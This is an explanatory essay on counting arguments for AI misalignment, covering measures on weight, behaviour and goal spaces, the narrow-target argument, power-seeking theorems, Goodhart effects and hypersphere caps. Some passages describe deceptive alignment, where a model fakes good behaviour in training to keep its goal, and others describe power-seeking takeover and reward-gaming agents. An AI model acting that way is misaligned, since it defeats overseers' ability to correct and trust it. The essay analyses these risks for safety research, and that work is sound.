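# How large a share of possible AI models is aligned: high-dimensional geometry and counting arguments

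## What it means to say that a share of models is aligned

An AI system is *aligned* if it pursues the aims that its developers or users intend, and *misaligned* if it pursues others. Researchers in AI safety disagree about how often present methods will produce misaligned systems, partly because they disagree about what share of all possible systems is aligned. According to the *narrow-target argument*, acceptable goals are a tiny part of all possible goals, so a training process without fine control over which goal it instils will probably instil an unacceptable one. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, an analysis of deception by AI systems, considers this one of the most basic concerns about misalignment. To judge the argument, one has to know what a "possible system" is and how one could count such systems.

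### Weights, loss and training

Nearly all current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a formula that turns one list of numbers into another, using adjustable numbers called *weights* (or *parameters*). Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, gives the example of a colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels. Three numbers describe each pixel, so the network receives 30,000 numbers, and it has to return 0 for a dog or 1 for a cat. A language model works the same way, but its numbers stand for pieces of text, and it often has billions of weights.

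Training means finding good values for the weights. Developers define a *loss*, a number that grows as the network's answers on the training examples get worse, and a computer changes the weights step by step to lower it. Hanada compares the loss to the height of the ground on a very dark night: put down a ball, let it roll a little, stop it, and repeat. In symbols, each step replaces a weight $\theta_i$ by

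$$\theta_i - \epsilon \, \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_i}$$

where $J$ is the loss, the derivative is the slope of the ground in the direction of that weight, and the small number $\epsilon$ sets the length of the step. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), the standard method, estimates the slope at each step from a small random batch of examples. The ball may settle in a nearby dip instead of the lowest point, so the place where training ends can depend on where it began.

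### Weights, behaviours and goals

Someone who asks what share of possible models is aligned might be counting weight settings, behaviours or goals. These form different spaces, and the aligned share of one need not be close to the aligned share of another.

*Parameter space* (or weight space) is the set of all settings of a network's weights, with one dimension per weight. Each point is a complete network, and SGD traces a path through the space.

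*Behaviour space* is the set of all input-output functions that a system could have. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis defined the *parameter-function map* in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). It takes each setting of a network's weights to the function that the network then computes, and many settings can give the same function. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) calls the set of all weight settings that produce a given function its "neutral space", a term from evolutionary biology, where many genotypes can produce one phenotype.

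Neutral spaces differ enormously in size. Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions, and the network could express almost all of them. The team drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights, counted how often each function came up, and found that a few simple functions appeared repeatedly. By fitting a curve to the frequencies, they estimated that the most common function is about 39 orders of magnitude more probable than the rarest. Most of that range is extrapolated, since ten billion draws can directly reveal only about ten orders of magnitude, but even the observed part shows that a claim about most functions is very different from a claim about most weight settings.

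*Goal space*, the set of aims that a system might have, is the hardest to pin down. Carlsmith notes that it seems to be infinite, so goals can't literally be counted, and saying that there are "more" of one sort requires some way of assigning sizes to sets of goals. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, raise the deeper objection that an AI has no true underlying goal. In their view, it has learned many habits of response, which people may or may not find it useful to summarize as a goal. If they are right, a share of goals can only be worked out from behaviours.

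### Measure and threshold

A *measure* is a rule that gives each region of a space a size. Area and population are both measures on a map. A capital city may cover a thousandth of its country's land but hold a fifth of its people, so "most of the country" is ambiguous until one chooses a measure.

The same thing happens with networks, as an example with two weights shows. A *perceptron*, the simplest building block of a network, takes two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ is greater than zero, and 0 otherwise. With $b = -1.5$ and both weights equal to 1, it computes AND, outputting 1 only when both inputs are 1. If $b$ stays at −1.5 and each weight can take any value from 0 to 2, the possible networks fill a square, which splits into five regions, one for each function the perceptron can compute. If the weights can range from 0 to 4 instead, the square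 is bigger and the same five functions take up different shares of it.

| Function | Region | Share of area, weights 0 to 2 | Share of area, weights 0 to 4 | Inputs (of 4) where it agrees with AND |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 0 | $w_1 + w_2$ at most 1.5 | 28% | 7% | 3 |
| AND | sum above 1.5, neither weight above 1.5 | 28% | 7% | 4 |
| Copy $x_1$ | only $w_1$ above 1.5 | 19% | 23% | 3 |
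| Copy $x_2$ | only $w_2$ above 1.5 | 19% | 23% | 3 |
| OR | both weights above 1.5 | 6% | 39% | 2 |

If the designer wants a model that computes AND, one function in five is aligned. By area in weight space, the share is 28% in the small square and 7% in the large one. If the designer accepts one wrong answer in four, every function except OR counts as aligned, and the shares by area rise to 94% and 61%. All these figures are correct, but the share of aligned models is undefined until we specify the space, the measure and the threshold for "aligned".

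For real systems, the threshold for calling a model aligned is at least as contentious as the measure. If a model's goal must match the intended goal exactly, hardly anything qualifies, including people. A far looser threshold requires only that the model never do anything catastrophic in the situations it will actually meet, and many imperfect goals might satisfy it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) has a separate category, "approximate alignment", for models whose goal matches the intended one to within some error. How much error is tolerable depends on what the model has the power to do.

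### Deceptive alignment

Good behaviour in training does not show that a model is over the threshold. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term *deceptive alignment* for cases where a model behaves well in training as a means to some other goal. They illustrate it with an agent on a three-by-three grid. The designers want the agent to go to corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible over five rounds. Training takes up the first two rounds, and if the agent goes to B in either, training changes its goal to A. An agent that goes to B in the first round therefore gets there only once, while one that goes to A in both training rounds keeps its goal and reaches B in the other three.

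According to the same paper, the strategy makes sense only if the model has a goal that extends beyond the next update of its weights, knows that something is selecting it and for what, and expects the threat of modification to end. Deceptive alignment is also called *scheming*, and a model that does it is a *schemer*, though Carlsmith reserves "schemer" for models that play along to gain power.

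A schemer and an honest model can give identical answers during training, so nobody can tell them apart from training behaviour alone, as Hubinger (2022) stresses in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. Two such models are the same point in a behaviour space unless the space includes inputs from after training, such as rounds three to five on the grid.

The *counting argument* is that many goals would give a model a reason to fake good behaviour in training, while only a few specific goals lead to good behaviour without faking. Most models that do well in training are therefore schemers, so training will probably produce one.

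### Why the useful share is conditional

The counting argument compares only models that already do well in training. It needs this restriction because a random point in weight space is almost never a capable system. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues (2024) studied networks with random weights and found that each architecture favours functions of a particular level of complexity, which is low for popular architectures. A language model that computes such a simple function could return much the same output for every prompt, and it would then be neither aligned nor dangerous.

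In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) studied Pythia 31M, a very small language model. They estimated the chance that random weights, drawn from the distribution used to set them before training, would land in the region around the trained model where behaviour stays nearly the same. They defined this as behaviour within 0.01 nats of Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. Their estimate was about one in 10^360,000,000. The method tends to underestimate such volumes, and the figure covers only the region around one network, not every network that can produce English. Training still produced this model, so the tiny probability does not imply that training a language model is hopeless.

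A statement like "aligned models fill a vanishing fraction of weight space" is therefore close to empty. Capable misaligned models may well fill a vanishing fraction too. The share that bears on the question is

$$\frac{\mu(\text{aligned and capable})}{\mu(\text{capable})}$$

where $\mu$ is the chosen measure. If capable networks take up 10^−1000 of the space and the aligned ones among them 2 × 10^−1001, the raw share of aligned networks looks like a death sentence, and the conditional share is 20%.

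*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) defines the same quantity for single functions. $P(f)$ is the probability that random weights compute the function $f$, and $P(S)$ is the total probability of all functions that fit a training set $S$ without error. If $f$ fits $S$, its conditional share is $P(f)/P(S)$. "Capable" here means "fits the training data", which is another threshold that somebody has to choose.

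### From shares to odds

A conditional share is the chance of getting an aligned model if one drew weights at random and kept only the capable draws. Developers do not build networks that way, so the share is still not a forecast. Mingard and colleagues therefore define a separate probability, that the training method arrives at $f$, and a short identity connects the two.

Let $A$ be the region of aligned, capable models and $M$ the region of misaligned, capable ones. Write $P(A)$ and $P(M)$ for the probabilities that training ends in each, and take any measure $\mu$ that gives both regions a finite size above zero. Then

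$$\frac{P(A)}{P(M)} = \frac{\mu(A)}{\mu(M)} \times \frac{P(A)/\mu(A)}{P(M)/\mu(M)}$$

The left side is the odds of getting an aligned model rather than a misaligned one. The right side is the *measure ratio* multiplied by the *preference ratio*. Arguments about shares are about the measure ratio. The preference ratio compares the average probability that training puts on each unit of measure in the two regions; "preference" is only a label for this number. The measures cancel, so the identity holds for every training method and every choice of $\mu$.

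In the perceptron example, we can count AND as aligned and OR as misaligned, and ignore the other functions. Suppose that some training method always ends inside the small square and yields AND twice as often as OR.

| Measure | Measure ratio, AND to OR | Preference ratio | Odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Area, weights 0 to 2 | 4.5 | 0.44 | 2 |
| Area, weights 0 to 4 | 0.18 | 11.1 | 2 |
| One unit per function | 1 | 2 | 2 |

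AND is the much larger target under the first measure and the much smaller one under the second. The odds are two to one under both, because changing the measure multiplies one ratio and divides the other by the same factor. So we can't predict the result of training from a claim about shares unless we also know something about the preference ratio under the *same* measure. Anyone who infers "training will probably produce one" directly from "there are more of them" is assuming that the preference ratio is near 1, or at least not far enough from 1 to reverse the result.

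Some researchers openly make that assumption about volume in weight space. The research group EleutherAI describes a "basin volume hypothesis", on which the odds of training ending in one region rather than another roughly follow the ratio of their volumes. Experiments can test this claim about SGD. A comparable claim about goals has no obvious test, because there is no agreed way to measure the size of a region of goal space.

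Carlsmith supposes, for illustration, that there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every goal of another kind. If each step of gradient descent can cut the space of goals at least in half, 100 steps are enough to cancel the other goals' disadvantage, and a large training run has far more steps than that. In the identity, multiplying a measure ratio of 2^−100 by a preference ratio of 2^100 gives even odds. But this works only if the halvings remove schemer-like goals and keep the others. Steps that remove both in equal proportion leave the preference ratio at 1, however many steps there are.

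## The argument that aligned goals are a narrow target

The narrow-target argument began as the weaker claim that AI systems could in principle have almost any goal. In a 2008 blog post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drew a map of possible minds on which all of humanity was a tiny dot. A trillion bits can specify up to 2^1,000,000,000,000 minds, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one has some property has as many chances to be true. Yudkowsky concluded that people should resist generalising about what "AIs" will do. This does not show how common any particular kind of mind is, or which kind developers would build.

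In 2009 Yudkowsky added that human value is fragile. People value many different things, and he thought a future that lacked only one of them could be nearly worthless. For example, a mind that had every other human value but never got bored might find one excellent experience and replay it forever.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the claim about variety the *orthogonality thesis*, which says that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligent system could, for example, devote itself to counting the grains of sand on Boracay. The thesis concerns only logical possibility. Bostrom notes that it does not imply that giving such a system a chosen goal would be easy. Nor does it imply that this would be hard. He also lists three possible grounds for predicting what a superintelligent system will do: its designers may have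 succeeded in engineering its goal, it may have inherited human motives (if it is a copy of a human brain, for example), or it may have reasons to act in a certain way that hold for almost any goal. If the designers succeed, the rarity of aligned goals makes no difference.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, turned these ideas into a forecast in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a passage quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, they predict that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* finds three explicit premises in the book: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this are doomed. The narrow-target argument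 is meant to support the second premise. The philosopher Will MacAskill, who reviewed the book critically, reconstructs the argument in two steps: aligned goals are a small part of the space of goals, and almost all goals make power and self-preservation useful.

To get from there to a forecast of catastrophe, one needs four premises:

1. Aligned goals are a small share of all goals.
2. Most other goals lead a system to seek power at people's expense.
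3. A near miss is about as bad as a wide one.
4. Training does not aim well enough to hit the target.

### The share of goals that are aligned

Suppose a goal has 100 features, each either right or wrong, and we settle each one by tossing a fair coin. The share of aligned goals then depends on how many features must be right.

| Features that must be right | Share of goals that qualify |
| --- | --- |
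| All 100 | 8 × 10^−31 |
| At least 90 | 1.5 × 10^−17 |
| At least 75 | 3 × 10^−7 |
| At least 60 | 2.8% |

Only a tiny share of models meets even a fairly forgiving standard, because a hundred independent coin tosses rarely give far more than fifty heads. So the premise doesn't require perfection, but it does depend heavily on the features being independent. Suppose instead that models trained on human writing tend to get the features right or wrong together, and that one in ten gets them all right. The share is then at least 10% under every standard in the table.

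Critics of the premise make a looser version of Bostrom's point about inheritance. Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* argues that AI systems will occupy only a small corner of the space of minds, as humans do, because real data usually fill only a small part of the high-dimensional space they lie in, and developers train AI systems mostly on text that people wrote. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which defends the book, draws the opposite conclusion from present systems. It describes them as a mess of conflicting and often very strange drives, even though companies try hard to make them behave like normal people.

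This disagreement is about the goals that training on human data could produce. Aligned goals may well be a tiny share of all conceivable goals, and some defenders of the argument hold that this is true by every reasonable measure. (One alternative to counting goals is to weight them by simplicity.) But aligned goals could still be a large share of the goals that training could plausibly instil, and nobody has a count of those.

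### Power as a means to most goals

The rarity of aligned goals would matter little if most other goals were harmless. The usual reason for thinking they aren't is Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis*. A system is more likely to achieve its final goal, whatever that is, if it continues to exist and keeps that goal. Systems with very different goals will therefore probably pursue some of the same means, which many researchers think include power and resources.

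Turner, Smith and colleagues turned a version of this argument into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They work with *Markov decision processes*, simple models in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number, and a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much discounted reward as possible.

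In this setting, the power of a state is the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect from state $s$ under reward function $R$, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent cannot control. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

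If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle either there or in one neighbouring state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. A state from which the agent can settle in any of $n$ states has a power of $n/(n+1)$.

Turner and colleagues define what *most* reward functions favour by taking any one reward function and shuffling its values among the states in every possible way. An action that keeps more options open tends to be optimal, meaning that at least half of the shuffled versions favour it, whichever reward function one starts from.

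Their standard example has an agent that can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down, and it can't go back. It could then stay forever in one of four states: shutdown, one state in the left room and two in the right room. Suppose it wants the highest average reward in the long run. Shutting down can be the best choice only if shutdown has the highest reward of the four. Shuffling the rewards puts the highest one there a quarter of the time, so at least three quarters of the shuffles favour staying on. Turner and Tadepalli proved this stronger bound in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), and they suggest that in Pac-Man perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal to die immediately. Their paper also relaxes the assumption that the agent is optimal. The argument depends instead on whether changing a parameter,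 such as the reward function, can redirect the agent towards different outcomes.

The mathematics is sound, but it does not by itself give a forecast, because shuffling gives every rearrangement of the rewards the same weight, and that is a choice of measure. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a person who can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to shuffle these numbers, 18 give a crime the highest value. That is three quarters, the same fraction as in the example with the two rooms, but it is almost no evidence of how likely a passer-by is to commit a crime, because upbringing does not shuffle people's values. Thorstad argues that training may not shuffle an AI's values either, so the preference ratio in the odds identity may be very far from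 1.

Thorstad also asks what happens if the designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave, each of which might represent counting a different sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If real agents would behave this way, the designers have an easy way to keep them harmless. If they would instead treat all of Dreamland as roughly equivalent to shutdown, then counting states is not a good guide to their behaviour. I find the second answer much more believable, and Thorstad leans towards it too. It also weakens the original example, since the number of states in a room depends on how finely the modeller divides it.

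Power in this sense also doesn't separate aligned systems from misaligned ones, since a system that wants to help people can do so better with more options. The worrying claim is that a system would seek power to the point of disempowering humanity, and that depends on how strongly it wants power and what else it cares about. Thorstad compares power to money, which is useful for most human goals, though few people would rob a bank even if they could get away with it. Svarc's *Defending Alignment* makes the same point about a father who needs some resources to care for his children, but for whom more power is not always better. The premise requires what Svarc calls "Instrumental Power Risk", the claim that for a wide range of plausible goals, pursuing power is the system's best option all things considered, even if doing so destroys humanity.

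In "Instrumental Divergence", Dmitri Gallow considers what follows if an agent's desires are random. As Thorstad reports, Gallow finds that such agents may tend to favour choices that preserve their options, but doubts that disempowering humanity is one of those choices. Disempowering humanity could close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. And an agent biased towards keeping its options open need not do everything it can to secure them. Gallow concludes that deriving dangerous power-seeking requires more substantial assumptions about what the agents are like.

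One such assumption concerns risk. MacAskill suggests that a misaligned system might be risk-averse and so avoid a takeover attempt that could fail. *A reply to MacAskill* points out that leaving people in charge is also risky, since they might build a rival system, and that a takeover becomes less risky as the system's abilities grow. Both are right about some systems. The premise is most plausible for a system whose goals extend far into the future, take enormous resources to satisfy and place little value on people staying in control. Whether training produces such goals depends on how training works, which we can't learn by counting reward functions.

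### Near misses

Some errors in a goal are harmless. Thorstad mentions a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, which is misaligned in the strict sense but not dangerous. The error in Yudkowsky's boredom example is just as easy to describe, but it would be disastrous. Two pieces of mathematics help to explain the difference.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell model a world with several features that compete for limited resources. People are better off with more of each feature, but an AI optimises a proxy goal that covers only some of them. If it keeps optimising until it settles, it drives every omitted feature down to its lowest possible level, because any resources used on those could have gone to the features in its goal. Under further conditions, people's total utility falls without limit.

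How much people lose depends on how the features combine. With ten equally important features and ten units of resources, the ideal is one unit each. An AI whose goal omits one feature gives nothing to that one and 10/9 of a unit to each of the others. If people's utility is the sum of the square roots of the ten amounts, it falls from 10 to about 9.5, a loss of 5%. If it is the product of the ten amounts, it falls from 1 to 0. Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile is in effect a claim that human values are more like the product.

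The theorem also assumes that the AI optimises without restraint and that nobody corrects it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better if the proxy can refer to every feature, or if they can update it over time.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Jacek Karwowski and colleagues studied goals that point in slightly the wrong direction. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimise for it. In a Markov decision process, a policy can be described by how often it visits each state, which makes it a point in a many-sided solid. A reward function is a direction in the same space, so there is an angle between the true reward and the proxy used in its place. If that angle is below 90 degrees, the true reward rises as long as the policy moves straight in the proxy's direction. When the policy reaches a wall of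 the solid, it has to slide along the wall, and the true reward can then fall.

In a two-dimensional example, let the true reward be $x$ and the proxy $x + y$, so that the two directions are 45 degrees apart. The available policies are the points where neither $x$ nor $y$ is negative, $y$ is at most 2, and $x + y/2$ is at most 1.5. Starting from (0, 0), the AI moves diagonally until it reaches the boundary at (1, 1), and the true reward rises from 0 to 1. The proxy is higher further along the boundary, so the AI moves on to (0.5, 2), and the true reward falls to 0.5. Karwowski and colleagues give a rule for stopping early enough that provably avoids this drop, but people would have to know in advance a bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward.

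A small angle isn't enough to make a proxy safe, because the loss also depends on which options exist. Suppose a system must choose between the points (1, 0) and (0, 10), the true reward is still $x$, and the proxy is off by one degree towards $y$. The proxy scores the first point at about 1.00 and the second at 0.17, so the system chooses correctly. If the second point is (0, 100) instead, the proxy scores it at 1.75, so the system chooses it and the true reward falls to zero, even though the angle is the same. Thorstad calls this kind of danger "rapid swamping", where a system can achieve so much of some other goal that this outweighs the harm of disempowering people.

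MacAskill had described present AI systems as imperfectly but not catastrophically misaligned. In its best argument on the subject, *A reply to MacAskill* argues that the main problem is that AI systems find new and better options over time, rather than the imperfection itself. An error that made no difference among the options available in 2025 could determine which option a superintelligence chooses.

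Katja Grace, a researcher at the organisation AI Impacts, objects that learned concepts can be close enough. Image generators learned to produce convincing faces without anyone listing the parts, even though a face without a nose is horrifying, so AI systems may be able to learn human values with similar accuracy. This is good evidence against the idea that developers will leave out something like boredom because they forgot to write it down, but weaker evidence about optimisation. An image generator produces typical faces, while a system that searches for whatever scores highest on its learned concept of a face may end up with something that is not a face at all. The premise therefore requires a system that has an imperfect goal and pushes it to extremes, among options where the error matters, with no one able to step in. People could live with a system that has only a roughly right idea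 of what they want if it acts on that idea in familiar ways.

### Aim

MacAskill's main objection to the narrow-target argument is that we can infer little from a target's small size about whether someone aiming at it will hit it. A person with a gun may hit a target even though most directions in which they could fire would miss. Defenders of the argument have answered that this depends on where the target is, since they can confidently predict that someone firing a musket at a target past the Moon will miss.

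A round target one metre across, seen from 100 metres away, takes up about one in 160,000 of all directions. If a gun's shots scatter evenly over a circle one degree across, centred on the target, about one in three will hit. If the target were 400,000 kilometres away, a little past the Moon, the same scatter would give about one hit in 50 trillion shots. MacAskill is right that the share of all directions is the wrong quantity, but his opponents are right that the target's size still matters relative to the scatter of the shots. The premise therefore needs an estimate of how precisely training can aim, which the size of goal space does not provide.

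Those who expect developers to miss a narrow target argue that developers don't know how to give a model human values. Developers could try to write the values down, but philosophers have attempted this for millennia with modest progress. They could instead train a system to work out what people value and act on it, but they would need a training signal that reliably produces this motive, and on this view no laboratory has one. Human behaviour can't provide that signal, since people's drives are inconsistent and their actions reflect them only loosely.

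Critics reply that grammatical text is also a tiny target. There are about 10^94 ways to string together 20 words from a vocabulary of 50,000. Even if a writer always had 100 acceptable choices for the next word, only one string in 10^54 would be acceptable, yet language models produce acceptable strings almost every time. The estimate for Pythia 31M suggests that weights capable of this are an even smaller fraction of all possible weights. The small size of a target is therefore not enough to show that training will miss it.

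It is less clear whether training can shape a model's goals as well as it shapes its grammar. The loss depends directly on which words the model predicts, but only indirectly on its goals. Critics of the argument reply that developers select for ability and goals together, because a system that wanted to kill people would be a poor translator. That holds only if the system acts on its goal during training, which a deceptively aligned system would not do.

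Training has sometimes failed to produce the intended goals. Thorstad describes an agent that earned reward for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, came to collect keys for their own sake and ignored the chests when there were plenty of keys. He doubts that such failures will scale up to catastrophe, because the systems were simple and a language model trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But this is mainly evidence that the model understands morality, since a model that understood morality but cared about something else could give the same answer.

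Svarc is similarly unimpressed by a well-known collection of cases from Rohin Shah and colleagues. In one, a language model meant to evaluate simple expressions asked the user a needless question before answering. The researchers designed many of their examples to display the problem, so, as they acknowledge, the examples give little information about how often it occurs in practice. We can't estimate that rate from a list of failures unless we also know the total number of cases.

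*A reply to MacAskill*, which defends the book, argues from how training works rather than from counting. It argues that training for success produces minds with many internal drives that happen to balance out to good performance in training, and that companies patch the visible failures without understanding their causes. A powerful system will then meet situations in which the drives no longer balance. The reply compares this to a ruler who feels safe from a coup because his general gets only one new soldier a day. However slowly the army grows, tests done while the general is too weak to seize power are a poor guide to what he will do once he is strong enough. If this is right, training has a systematic error that appears only when the stakes are high, and the error would remain even if aligned goals filled half of goal space.

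This argument is about what training does, so it needs evidence about training. A review in Lawfare lists the difficulty of alignment among the questions the book leaves open. MacAskill, who put the existential risk from AI at 1–10% in a podcast interview, grants that present alignment work may be insufficient. In the comments under the reply, he asks how anyone can be confident that it will remain insufficient, even with help from AI systems of roughly human ability and extra time gained by controlling them.

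## Spherical caps and concentration: how rare a nearby direction is

The coin-toss example treated each feature of a goal as right or wrong. A goal can also give a feature too much or too little importance, and modeling a goal as a direction in space allows for this. Suppose $d$ numbers describe the state of the world, one for each feature someone might care about. A goal gives each feature a weight, which may be negative, and a system with that goal prefers the state with the highest weighted sum. Doubling all the weights changes none of its choices, so only the direction of the list of weights matters. Every goal is then a point on a sphere in $d$ dimensions.

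If the AI's weights are $w_i$ and the human weights are $h_i$, the cosine of the angle between the two directions is

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\sum_i w_i h_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i h_i^2}}$$

The cosine of the angle between the AI's goal and the human goal is 1 if the goals are the same, 0 if they are at right angles (*orthogonal*), and −1 if they are exact opposites. Suppose an AI counts as aligned if the cosine is at least some threshold $t$. The aligned goals then form a *spherical cap*, the part of the sphere's surface within a given angle of the human direction. If every direction is equally likely, the aligned share is the size of the cap divided by the size of the whole surface, a ratio that can be calculated exactly.

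### The size of a cap

Imagine cutting the sphere into thin slices at right angles to the human direction. The slice at cosine $x$ is itself a sphere with one dimension fewer and a radius of $\sqrt{1-x^2}$, so slices near the human direction are smaller than slices near the equator. In more dimensions the same difference in radius makes a much bigger difference in size. Li (2011), in *Concise Formulas for the Area and Volume of a Hyperspherical Cap*, adds up slices like these, and the result for the cap's share of the surface is

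$$\text{share} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, I_{1-t^2}\!\left(\tfrac{d-1}{2},\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

for $t$ between 0 and 1. Here $I$ is the regularised incomplete beta function, which most statistical software can compute:

$$I_x(a,b) = \frac{\int_0^x u^{a-1}(1-u)^{b-1}\,du}{\int_0^1 u^{a-1}(1-u)^{b-1}\,du}$$

*Area and volume of hypersphere cap* (Cook, 2023) gives the same formula with $\sin^2\theta$ in place of $1-t^2$. In three dimensions, the formula reduces to $(1-t)/2$. On a globe, the cap with $t = 0.9$ around the North Pole is everything north of about 64 degrees latitude, which is 5% of the surface.

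| Cosine at least | Angle at most | d = 3 | d = 10 | d = 100 | d = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 26° | 5% | 0.008% | 9 × 10^−38 | 8 × 10^−363 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 25% | 5.9% | 5 × 10^−8 | 10^−64 |
| 0.1 | 84° | 45% | 38% | 16% | 0.08% |

At a threshold of 0.9, when the number of dimensions $d$ is large, each additional dimension multiplies the share by about 0.44 ($\sqrt{1-0.9^2}$). The share therefore depends so heavily on $d$ that quoting it means little without explaining where $d$ came from.

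For rough estimates, mathematicians often use the simpler bound

$$\text{share} \le e^{-dt^2/2}$$

*An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry* (Ball, 1997) contains a short proof that a cap's share of the sphere is at most $e^{-dt^2/2}$, for thresholds $t$ up to about 0.71. Joining every point of the cap to the centre of the sphere gives a cone with a rounded end. The cone's share of the solid ball equals the cap's share of the surface. The cone also fits inside a smaller ball of radius $\sqrt{1-t^2}$, whose volume is $(1-t^2)^{d/2}$ times that of the original, which is at most $e^{-dt^2/2}$. With $t = 0.5$, the smaller ball is only 13% narrower, but in 100 dimensions it has less than a millionth of the volume.

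The bound never underestimates the share, but it can be very loose. For $t = 0.9$ and $d = 100$, it gives about 3 × 10^−18, which is more than 19 orders of magnitude above the true share.

### Concentration around a right angle

Even with a threshold as low as 0.1, the share in 1,000 dimensions is below one in a thousand, because nearly all directions are almost at right angles to the human one. If we rotate the axes so that the human direction is the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of a random point on the sphere. The squares of all $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages $1/d$. A typical cosine is therefore about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, or 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000.

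On an ordinary globe, the band around the equator where the cosine is between −0.1 and 0.1 covers 10% of the surface. The same band covers 68% in 100 dimensions and 99.8% in 1,000. Mathematicians call this *concentration of measure*. Roughly, a quantity that depends on many independent inputs, but not much on any single one, takes nearly the same value almost every time. The most familiar example is the proportion of heads in a long run of coin tosses. Cook (2023), in *Random points in a high-dimensional orthant*, demonstrates near-orthogonality by simulation.

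Two goals that are both close to a third must be fairly close to each other, but a high-dimensional space has room for a great many goals that are nearly unrelated. Frankl and Maehara prove in *Some Geometric Applications of the Beta Distribution* (1990) that the maximum number of lines through a point, with every pair nearly perpendicular, grows exponentially with the dimension.

The sphere is symmetrical, so the cap around the opposite of the human goal is the same size as the cap around the human goal. If goals were random directions in 100 dimensions, a goal that opposed human values with a cosine of −0.9 or below would be as rare as an aligned one. The typical goal would be nearly indifferent to human values. A system pursuing such a goal may still be dangerous if it takes resources that people need, but the danger would come from its actions rather than from hostility in the goal.

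The forum post *Proxi-Antipodes* models human values as a point in a space of many preferences and suggests calling a point "proxi-antipodal" if it is, for example, within 30% of the exact opposite. If that means at least 70% of the greatest possible distance from human values, the term covers about 98% of all directions in 10,000 dimensions, because two orthogonal directions are already 71% of that distance apart. Nearly all of the directions covered are unrelated to human values rather than opposed to them. The post is right that there are many different ways to be wrong, and that reversing a monstrous goal is not a reliable way to get a good one.

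Geometric orthogonality between two goals is also different from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which is about how intelligence relates to goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that many readers wrongly take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", which turns a claim about what is possible into a much stronger claim that alignment is extremely unlikely. The cap formula doesn't support that stronger claim unless every direction is equally likely.

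### When the draw favours the target

Some people think training leaves goals more or less random. *Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* argues that a sufficiently capable system will earn high reward in training whatever its goal is, because it sees that doing so is useful. Training then selects for capability but not for any particular goal.

Even if that is true, the directions may not be equally likely. A process can favour none of the goals that earn the same reward and still start from a very uneven distribution, for example because the system first learned to predict human writing. It therefore matters how much difference a bias towards the human direction would make.

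Suppose that people care equally about all $d$ features, and choose the signs so that all the human weights are positive. Let each of the AI's weights be an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and write $r = m/s$ for the size of the bias relative to the noise. In high dimensions, the sum of the AI's weights is close to $dm$, and the length of the list of weights is close to $\sqrt{d(m^2+s^2)}$. The human direction has a weight of $1/\sqrt{d}$ on every feature, so

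$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{dm/\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{d(m^2+s^2)}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

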